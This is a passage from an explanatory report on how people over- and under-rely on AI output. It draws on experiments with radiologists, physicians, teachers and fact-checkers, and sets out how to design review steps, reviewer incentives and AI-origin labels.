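The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that they do not. The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives the AI evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

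The radiologists also made a second mistake, which was to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own. Both readings come from the same X-ray, so part of what the AI detects is already in the radiologist's estimate. The model that best fitted the data was one in which radiologists made this mistake.

These mistakes interact, so the same habit can produce under-reliance in one case and automation bias in another. In an invented example, a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of fluid on the lung, and the AI's prediction by itself would multiply the odds by 8. A radiologist with the estimated weights arrives at 34%. If the prediction reflects entirely new information, the right answer is 67%, and 34% is much too low. If the prediction reflects only the shadow that the radiologist already considered, the right answer is still 20%, and 34% is too high.

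Lack of time cannot explain much of this, since the experiment set no time limit and the predictions slowed the radiologists by only 4%. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The weights are averages, however, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

### The same accuracy from a dipstick and an AI

The radiologists might have discounted the AI because they doubted its accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) addressed this possibility in *AI adoption by human experts* by fixing the accuracy in advance. In late 2025 they gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again.

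The researchers gave some physicians a result from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely, and gave others a result from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's records. Both groups were told that the method detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 60% of patients without one, so the same result should have changed their estimates equally.

The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians largely ignored the result, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

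The physicians who received AI results also failed to notice that a negative result was stronger evidence than a positive one. At the accuracy given, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result cuts them to a third. The table shows the effect of Huang and colleagues' estimated weights for a patient whose chance of infection starts at 50%.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
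|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with the AI | 65% | 35% |

Doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they had no such rule for the AI. Because of this difference, doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 38% less likely to drop the plan after a negative result from the AI than after a negative dipstick.

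In a second stage, every physician saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told half of them, on every screen, that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those physicians should have changed their estimates about 7 points less than the others, but both groups changed them by almost the same amount. A reviewer makes the same mistake by treating a second chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation. Different models can make the same error, and several have invented the same package names.

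The experiment shows that people can know a tool's accuracy and still use its results incorrectly. The tool was hypothetical and only moderately accurate, so we can't conclude that physicians would ignore an excellent one they had used for months.

### When to expect each mistake

The radiologists and the Danish physicians had evidence of their own, and the AI gave them only a probability or a yes-or-no result. The laypeople in the skin experiment and the physicians in Qazi's trial received a worked-out answer in fluent language. This suggests people give AI too little weight when they already have a view and the AI adds a bare number, and too much when it offers a finished answer before they have thought the question through. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and only the effect of answer order has direct experimental support here, from Xu's team.

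Most checking of references and advisories resembles the second situation, because the reviewer receives finished text and has no prior opinion on whether an obscure article exists. Under-reliance is more likely after a run of bad output, as when SQLite's lead developer told people they could probably assume new CVE entries were fake.

Doctors have also made poor use of language models' written answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. People may therefore not accept a model's answer even when it is fully written out.

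In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled results across many tasks and found that combining people with AI tended to help when people did better than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI did better. The experiments predate today's models, which outperform people on more tasks. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

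Arithmetic explains how a conscientious reviewer can make good output worse. Suppose the reviewer corrects every wrong item he flags and spoils every correct item he flags. Using the earlier symbols for prevalence (p), detection rate (d) and false positive rate (f), review then reduces the number of errors only if:

p·d > (1 − p)·f

If 5% of items are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors but also wrongly flags 5% of the correct items, the reviewer repairs 4% of all items and spoils 4.75%. As the AI improves and the share of wrong items falls, the same reviewer does more harm than good.

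This is a serious problem in diagnosis, where the doctor often has to decide before anyone knows the answer. It matters much less for a reference or a package name, because a reviewer who suspects an error can check the authoritative record before changing anything. A false alarm then takes time but doesn't add an error to the document.

### Whether expertise or distrust protects reviewers

Expertise helps against only some of these mechanisms. Experienced physicians resisted persuasive wrong explanations in the skin experiment, and Chris Rudge caught the invented book in the Deloitte report because he knew the author's field. But according to Caruso and colleagues, professional searchers, like novices, need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport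 screeners and is hard to reduce.

General skill also doesn't show who will use AI well. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

Distrust does not protect reviewers much either. In the Danish experiment, physicians who said they did not trust the tool, or could not see how it worked, were more likely to ignore it. Ignoring it would have protected them from a wrong result, but they also missed the correct ones. The physicians who ignored the AI prescribed antibiotics no better or worse in their own clinics than those who used it. They were no less familiar with generative AI, but their clinics relied more on telephone consultations and less on email and video.

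Distrust helps a reviewer catch more errors only if it leads to checking. A reviewer who rejects AI output on principle treats correct and incorrect items alike, as does one who accepts all of it.

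## Designing a review that catches errors

Neither training nor distrust reliably protected reviewers in those experiments, so an organisation that wants to catch more errors has to change how it arranges the review. It first decides which items a person will judge. Then it chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer sees and in what order, how much time each item gets, what happens after an objection, and whether someone else repeats the work.

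### Which cases go to a person

An organisation can let AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants earned rewards for accurately classifying statements as true or false, and some saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

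Call that probability x, and let V(x) be the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing it. The probabilities must be calibrated, which means that 80% of the statements rated at 80% really are true. Following the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so a person should decide only if:

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

In an invented example, the AI is 97% confident in its classifications of one group of statements, and people who see that number classify 90% of them correctly, so the AI should decide these alone. It is 55% confident on another group, and people classify 70% of those correctly, so people should decide them.

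In the experiment, people did worse than the AI whenever the AI was confident, almost entirely because they trusted their own impressions too much. The best design gave people only the cases where the AI was uncertain. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases added almost nothing. In a second round, the researchers tested five designs with participants, and each design's accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted.

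The best way to divide cases between people and AI changes as AI improves. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, people still received a substantial share of the cases, though much smaller than before. People and AI together were barely more accurate than the AI alone.

A chatbot doesn't normally attach a calibrated probability to each reference it writes, but a conventional program can select which references a person should check. For instance, the reference checker bibtex-updater could send the references it marks "uncertain" to a person rather than to a language model.

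A confidence threshold sends a case to a person only if the AI is unsure, but the AI may be confident because it lacks a relevant fact. In the X-ray experiment, for example, the AI did not have the patient's clinical history. In the skin study, people did better than the AI on images with atypical features or unrelated objects, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). If important information for a type of case lies outside the AI's input, it is safer to send every case of that type to a person, however confident the AI is.

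Another objection is that someone has to answer for the decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky accept that society may prefer people to make final decisions, and they found that the best design in that case is to show people the AI's estimate every time. Florida's court rule requires the signer to vouch for every citation, so a lawyer there can't rely on a program alone to approve any of them. But a signature makes a decision more accurate only if the signer has the time and evidence to check it. Where the law allows automatic decisions, a named person can still be accountable for them by setting the threshold, auditing a random sample and answering for the errors.

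### Who reviews

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the clearest figures on how far expertise protects a reviewer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
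|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got over half of the cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, so the percentages don't apply to hospitals.

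Experts' time is expensive, and much of the checking doesn't need it. An assistant can check whether an article exists and whether the cited authors match the record. It makes sense to save the expert for checking whether a source supports the claim, because a reader without the background may not notice that the source is about something else.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to make themselves stop and think when making a decision. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

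Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
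| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. This estimate is rough because the five-point drop could be due to chance.

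Reviewers can look up identifiers, so this kind of review adds only a few minutes and some irritation. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best on the AI's errors when using the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. Among them, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance.

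The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. The evidence for answering first comes from the skin study, in which people relied more on the AI when they saw its output before forming their own view.

A reviewer can't usefully guess whether an obscure article exists, so the method needs adapting for documents. To check whether a citation supports a claim, the reviewer can read the cited passage first, summarize in one sentence what it establishes, and only then read the claim in the report. Mismatches are easier to see this way than when the reviewer reads the claim first and goes looking for support. This takes longer, so it suits the claims that would do the most damage if wrong.

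### Warning lights

An interface can also direct attention to doubtful items. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this approach on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

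Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also received a behavioural nudge, meaning a change in presentation that steers people without restricting them. The registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes its two parts. The first was a line giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for each case. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

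- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and the usual safety warning stayed on the screen.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score averages the flawed and the correct cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge also made physicians reject correct advice. If the nudge had no effect on the three correct cases, it raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. If it lowered scores on the correct cases by 5 points, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 20. The researchers planned to compare results by signal, which would help answer this question.

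It is also unclear whether the nudge made anyone think harder. A red light is a second opinion from three models, and a physician could improve just by believing it. No group saw only the accuracy line or only the light, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The lights need only a few extra model queries per item. They would work less well on errors that the models share. If all three wrongly confirmed that an invented package exists, for example, it would get a green light. For an identifier, the light should therefore depend on a lookup in the authoritative record. The display can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, when people made every decision, a signal with three levels helped about as much as the exact probability.

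### Explanations and evidence

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reports a study in which explanations made people less likely to make "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation. Many AI tools explain their answers for the opposite purpose, to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning.

The article draws on an earlier experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Some screeners worked without AI. Others received a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, with or without a written reason. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

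An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that on matters of opinion, screeners followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons. On matters of fact, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts were just as susceptible as non-experts, but "expert" here meant someone connected with MIT Solve, such as an employee or sponsor, and not necessarily a health specialist.

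The two versions of the paper differ on how much harm the reasons did. In the 2025 conference version, both kinds of AI advice improved screening, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version that Wright quotes, only the advice without reasons improved decisions. With reasons, screeners rejected substantially more entries that an expert panel wanted to keep. In both versions, the reasons increased compliance without improving quality. The evidence for a loss of productive overrides comes from the later analysis, which treats the panel's opinion as the right answer.

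Based on the trial, MIT Solve says in *Did AI Get It Right?* that it will consider filtering out weaker applications automatically, while guarding against the rejection of good ones. If it does, it will need to audit a random sample of the rejected applications, because otherwise nobody would notice good ones rejected by mistake.

Other experiments show that the form of an explanation matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether AI answers were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was especially high when people saw only arguments for the answer, and lowest when they saw arguments for and against it.

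In the skin study, a wrong answer alone lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and a wrong answer with an explanation lowered it by 21.1%, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Most of the drop therefore came from the answer itself. Physicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with explanations.

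Some evidence also favours explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a language model's diagnoses in several formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2% compared with a bare diagnosis, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The larger gain over the list suggests that showing more alternatives does not always help.

These results are compatible if an explanation helps mainly when readers can test its steps. A radiologist can check on the scan whether the shadow is where the model puts it, but a screener who reads that an idea is not original enough has nothing comparable to check. No single experiment has tested this account, but it fits the finding that reasons swayed the MIT Solve screeners on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact.

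A reader can test a claim in a document against its source, which does not depend on the model. An explanation from the model that made the claim can repeat the same mistake in different words. In *Farris*, an AI could have written a persuasive paragraph about why the *Washington* case helped the client, but pages 983–84 of the opinion would have shown the lawyer that the court had ruled the other way.

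A reviewer given a link to a 90-page document still has to find the relevant passage, so the link should open there. Software should copy the passage directly from the source, because a model may misquote it, and include the surrounding paragraphs, because context can change a sentence's meaning. It should also display the passage beside the claim, because reviewers may not open the link. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, discusses a similar behavior in which people turn away from AI explanations even when these are available.

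Linked passages take more work to build than generated explanations, and they fail when the source is behind a paywall. They also can't reveal a contrary passage elsewhere in the document. None of the experiments above compared linked passages with explanations, so the case for linked passages rests on what a reviewer needs to check whether a source supports a claim.

### How many items per hour

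People skip verification more when they are under mental strain, according to a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A quota adds to the strain and limits how long a reviewer can look at each item.

Lijo's search curve gives a rough idea of the second effect. The table assumes that a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and that 5% of items contain one.

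| Items per hour | Detection rate | Errors found per hour | Errors missed per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18% | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 33% | 0.49 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 63% | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.19 | 0.2 |

The fastest reviewer finds the most errors per hour but also misses the most. A manager who rewards errors found per hour will therefore get fast, shallow checking. This assumes a relationship between speed and errors caught that is untested and leaves out fatigue, so an organisation should find its own pace by measuring how many seeded errors its reviewers catch at two or three speeds.

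Reviewers also need a reason to use the time they have. Suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer effort e, and that the reviewer earns a bonus B for each error caught. With prevalence p and detection rate d, careful checking is worth the reviewer's while only if:

B > e / (p·d)

If a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the bonus for each error caught must exceed 250 minutes' pay when 5% of items are wrong, and 2,500 minutes' pay when 0.5% are. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that likewise concludes that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, and that some firms may rationally prefer a worse system that keeps their staff alert.

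The bonus could be smaller if it were also paid for seeded errors, because reviewers would find something more often, but they would spend time on errors that were planted. Money may not be enough, though, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists in the X-ray experiment. Wharton also suggests relying on AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

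### Rejecting without penalty

A reviewer who objects often has to explain the delay, while one who approves a bad document may never hear about it. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an item is wrong, M the personal cost of missing an error and F the personal cost of a false alarm. A self-interested reviewer objects only if q·M > (1 − q)·F, or:

q > F / (F + M)

With the losses from the court filing example (3,000 minutes for a miss and 20 for a false alarm), the law firm would want its reviewer to object to any citation with more than a 0.7% chance of being invented. But if the reviewer faces 20 minutes of argument after every false alarm, and the firm traces only one miss in a hundred back to the reviewer, the reviewer's M is 30 minutes. The threshold then rises to 40%, so the reviewer would approve a citation with a one in three chance of being invented.

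Reviewers can also feel pressure to reject. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the MIT Solve researchers partly attribute the extra rejections to uncertainty, which can make rejecting an idea feel easier to justify than approving it. A review design should make the less harmful mistake easier to make.

A citation should usually be left out until someone has approved it. The reviewer should be able to object by noting what they looked up, without proving that the item is false. According to *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026), the ICO's guidance also recommends reviewers with the authority and independence to challenge decisions, manageable caseloads, a log of overrides with reasons, and a fallback option. These recommendations address the right incentives, but they are guidance, not experimental results. They also produce more false alarms,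 which the log can measure.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and work independently, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, compared with 30% for a single reviewer. But if both defer to the same AI output, their reviews are no longer independent. They miss the same errors, and the share that gets through approaches 30% again.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the share that both miss is:

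m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

| Correlation, ρ | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.29 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors, adding the second cuts the misses by less than half once the correlation between their misses is above about 0.29. Reviewers who never confer can reach that level because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but both miss about 15% of the errors.

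A second reviewer doubles the labour and adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of correct items by mistake, and one objection is enough to flag an item, the two together wrongly flag 9.75% of correct items.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second removes one source of correlation between their errors, because neither can assume that the other has already done the work. Giving them different methods reduces the correlation further. One can compare each claim with its source, while the other recalculates every total from the original data without opening the draft's tables. A second reviewer who reads the same finished PDF, with the same AI-written summary at the top, adds much less.

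### Redesigning an approval step

In this invented example, a consulting firm uses AI to draft a report with 80 sourced claims. The project manager receives the PDF an hour before the deadline, along with an AI-written note on why the sources are reliable. The manager can click "Approve" or "Return to team". Returning it means missing the deadline, for which the manager is responsible.

| Weak step | Change | Reason |
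|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked up the references | A program checks every reference, and an assistant searches for those it can't confirm | Lookups don't need an expert, and they free the reviewer to read |
| The project manager reviews | A colleague who knows the subject and is not responsible for the deadline reviews | Knowledge helps people resist wrong answers, and the colleague loses nothing by objecting |
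| The reviewer reads the AI's claim first | For the 20 claims behind the recommendations, the reviewer reads the source first and writes down what it establishes | The AI's wording can't shape that first judgement |
| An AI-written note vouches for the sources | The firm deletes the note and shows each source passage beside its claim | The reviewer can test a passage but can only believe or doubt a note |
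| 80 claims in an hour | Eight minutes per claim, spread over several days | At 45 seconds each, there is no time to read a source |
| One button approves everything | Each claim needs its own approval, and unapproved claims come out | Forgetting or running out of time no longer lets an error through |
| One person signs | A second colleague checks the 20 key claims without seeing the first verdicts | Hidden verdicts keep the two checks more independent |
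| Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss | The firm seeds a few false claims and removes them before publication | The detection rate shows whether the other changes work |

Suppose that four of the 80 claims lack support, one of them among the 20 key claims. On Lijo's curve, a reviewer who spends 45 seconds per claim catches about 14% of these errors, so 3.4 of the four get through on average. At eight minutes per claim, the reviewer catches 80%, and 0.8 get through. Adding an independent second check of the key claims lowers that to about 0.6.

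Reading takes 13 hours and 20 minutes in the new design, up from one hour in the old one. The extra time is worthwhile if an unsupported claim in the published report would lose the firm more than about four and a half hours of work. That threshold doesn't count time spent on false alarms or the assistant's searches. If the firm can't spare that much reading time, it can have both colleagues check the 20 key claims, which takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, and spot-check a random sample of the other 60.

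## Labelling AI-generated material

A careful review is of little use to later readers if they can't tell what the reviewer checked. Someone deciding whether to patch a server after receiving an AI-drafted security advisory may have only a notice at the top to rely on. An origin label shows that AI produced or helped to produce the material, while a verification label shows who checked what, and against which record. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" gives neither kind of information.

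| Notice | Example | What it tells a reader who must decide whether to act |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Some AI output is wrong, with no hint about this item |
| Origin label | "AI-generated" | The usual error rate for such material applies, if the reader knows it |
| Verification label | "Ana Ruiz read all 12 cited pages on 3 December and removed one unsupported claim" | Which errors are now less likely, and which nobody looked for |

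A general warning is the same beside every claim, so it can't help a reader choose between them. Suppose that 5% of the claims in AI-drafted reports are wrong. A reader who sees an origin label would expect that error rate. If a reviewer catches and removes 80% of the errors, only about 1% of the remaining claims are wrong, but the origin label is the same before and after her review.

The European Commission (2026) acknowledges in its code of practice on AI labels that the labels tell people whether content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

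General warnings can also make people doubt true information. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that participants were slightly inclined to judge online news as false. The researchers concluded that lessons about generative AI will further weaken belief in genuine news unless they are carefully designed.

### Teachers and a wrong score

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether an origin label affects how well experts correct a mistake. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise wrongly scored 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair score by counting the correct ones.

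Some teachers saw four correct answers on the list, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between that score and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

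| Score shown | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.200, or 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval for lenient scores includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but in an analysis of both groups together, the label's effect did depend on whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

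Much of the error remained whichever label the teachers saw. On average, they removed about half of the three-point error when the score was too harsh and less than 40% when it was too lenient, even though the list practically gave them the answer. Some of the remaining error may be honest disagreement about how to mark, but seeing a wrong score first probably distorted the teachers' marks more than its label did.

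Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. After marking, the teachers rated the grader on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well they understood its reasoning. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers tested each separately and the two overlap. In the lenient case, teachers rated the AI lower on all five, which seems to have made them more willing to correct it.

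This explanation is less well supported than the main result. Teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both cases, though by a smaller margin for harsh scores. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

The label had a clear effect in the harsh case among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others are uncertain.

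Every teacher who saw the score was given a source for it, so the experiment can't show whether adding an AI label to an unlabelled score would help or harm. It does show that experts don't necessarily examine a score more closely when they know it came from AI. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". She wants training that shows people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

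### What labels do to readers

Readers usually have less information than the teachers did. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no label.

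The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the participants who were shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the lack of effect was not just due to people missing the label.

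The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than an ordinary notice. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers who ignored the label were not accepting false statements. The experiment therefore shows that an origin label barely changes how persuasive a message is, but it did not test how a label affects people's ability to spot errors.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared differently worded labels on misleading posts. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, compared with 0.27 for a label describing the image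 as manipulated. In the second, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. Readers therefore seem to respond more to a label about what is wrong with the content than to one about how it was made. Because every image was misleading, the experiments didn't measure how much the same labels would reduce belief in true content.

*Visible sources and invisible risks*, a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Science Communication*, reports that labels can make misinformation more credible. In the experiment, 433 people in China rated eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease, four accurate and four false. Some posts carried a red notice at the top saying that AI had generated the content. According to the paper, this label made false posts more credible and lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point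 scale.

The researchers suggest that readers see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes an accurate one less so. A simpler possibility is that the label just made readers less sure of their judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people found credible in a pretest and false posts that people mostly doubted, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle. The study used only four false posts on two subjects, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a general rule.

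### Whether labels make people check

These experiments measured different things, and only the teacher experiment measured how well people corrected an error.

| Experiment | Outcome measured | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Error left after a teacher's review | Larger for harsh scores, no clear change for lenient ones |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Support for a policy, judged accuracy, willingness to share | No clear change |
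| Wittenberg and colleagues | Belief, and stated willingness to share or look for more information | Less belief, no clear change in the rest |
| *Visible sources and invisible risks* | Judged credibility | Lower for accurate posts, higher for false ones |

None of the four recorded whether people opened a source or searched for one. The closest measure comes from Wittenberg and colleagues, who asked participants in two experiments how likely they were to look for more information about the post. The "AI-generated" label made no significant difference in either experiment. With all the labels taken together, participants said they were slightly less likely to look (by 0.11 and 0.08 standard deviations). That makes sense, because someone who has decided an image is fake has little reason to investigate it.

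Even if a label makes readers less likely to believe an AI-generated security advisory or legal reference, it still has to be checked, because a reader who distrusts every labelled advisory will also leave real flaws unpatched.

All three reader experiments took place in 2023 or 2024, when fewer people used AI regularly. Readers who now see such labels every day may react differently or stop noticing them.

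### When admitting AI use is costly

Labels on AI-generated material often depend on the author's honesty. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, required people to declare on the project's vulnerability report form whether they had used AI. The requirement worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting AI use (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

They had good reason to. The maintainers were tired of AI-written junk, and curl was still paying between $500 and $10,000 for a genuine flaw. If admitting AI use loses the author an amount g, someone discovers a false answer with probability h, and the penalty is S, a self-interested author tells the truth only if:

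h·S > g

In a hypothetical example, ticking the box to disclose AI use lowers a reporter's chance of a $500 payment from 5% to 2%, an average loss of $15. If one in ten false answers is detected, the penalty for lying must exceed $150 to outweigh that loss. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, tried banning people who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day, so the ban was almost no penalty. Public shaming worked somewhat better but did not stop the reports.

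If people answer dishonestly, a maintainer learns almost nothing from an unticked box. Suppose that 80 of 100 reports involve AI and one in ten of those 80 reporters admits it. Of the 92 reports without a declaration, 72, or 78%, still involve AI. The unticked box lowers the chance that a report involves AI by only two percentage points, which is too little to justify checking it less carefully.

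Respectable institutions may also be tempted to hide their use of AI. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that disclosing AI use at the start of a public health message made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of it. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell sharply. An institution that expects to be found out is therefore better off disclosing. But participants who received no disclosure did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages, so many institutions could reasonably expect not to be found out.

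Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labelling only some AI content could make the rest look authentic, although they note that the evidence for this is mixed.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has legally required some of these labels since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with one, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Organisations that use the systems, called "deployers" in the law, must tell people when they are exposed to deepfakes or to certain published text, according to the European Commission. PPC Land (2026) reports a maximum penalty of 3% of turnover.

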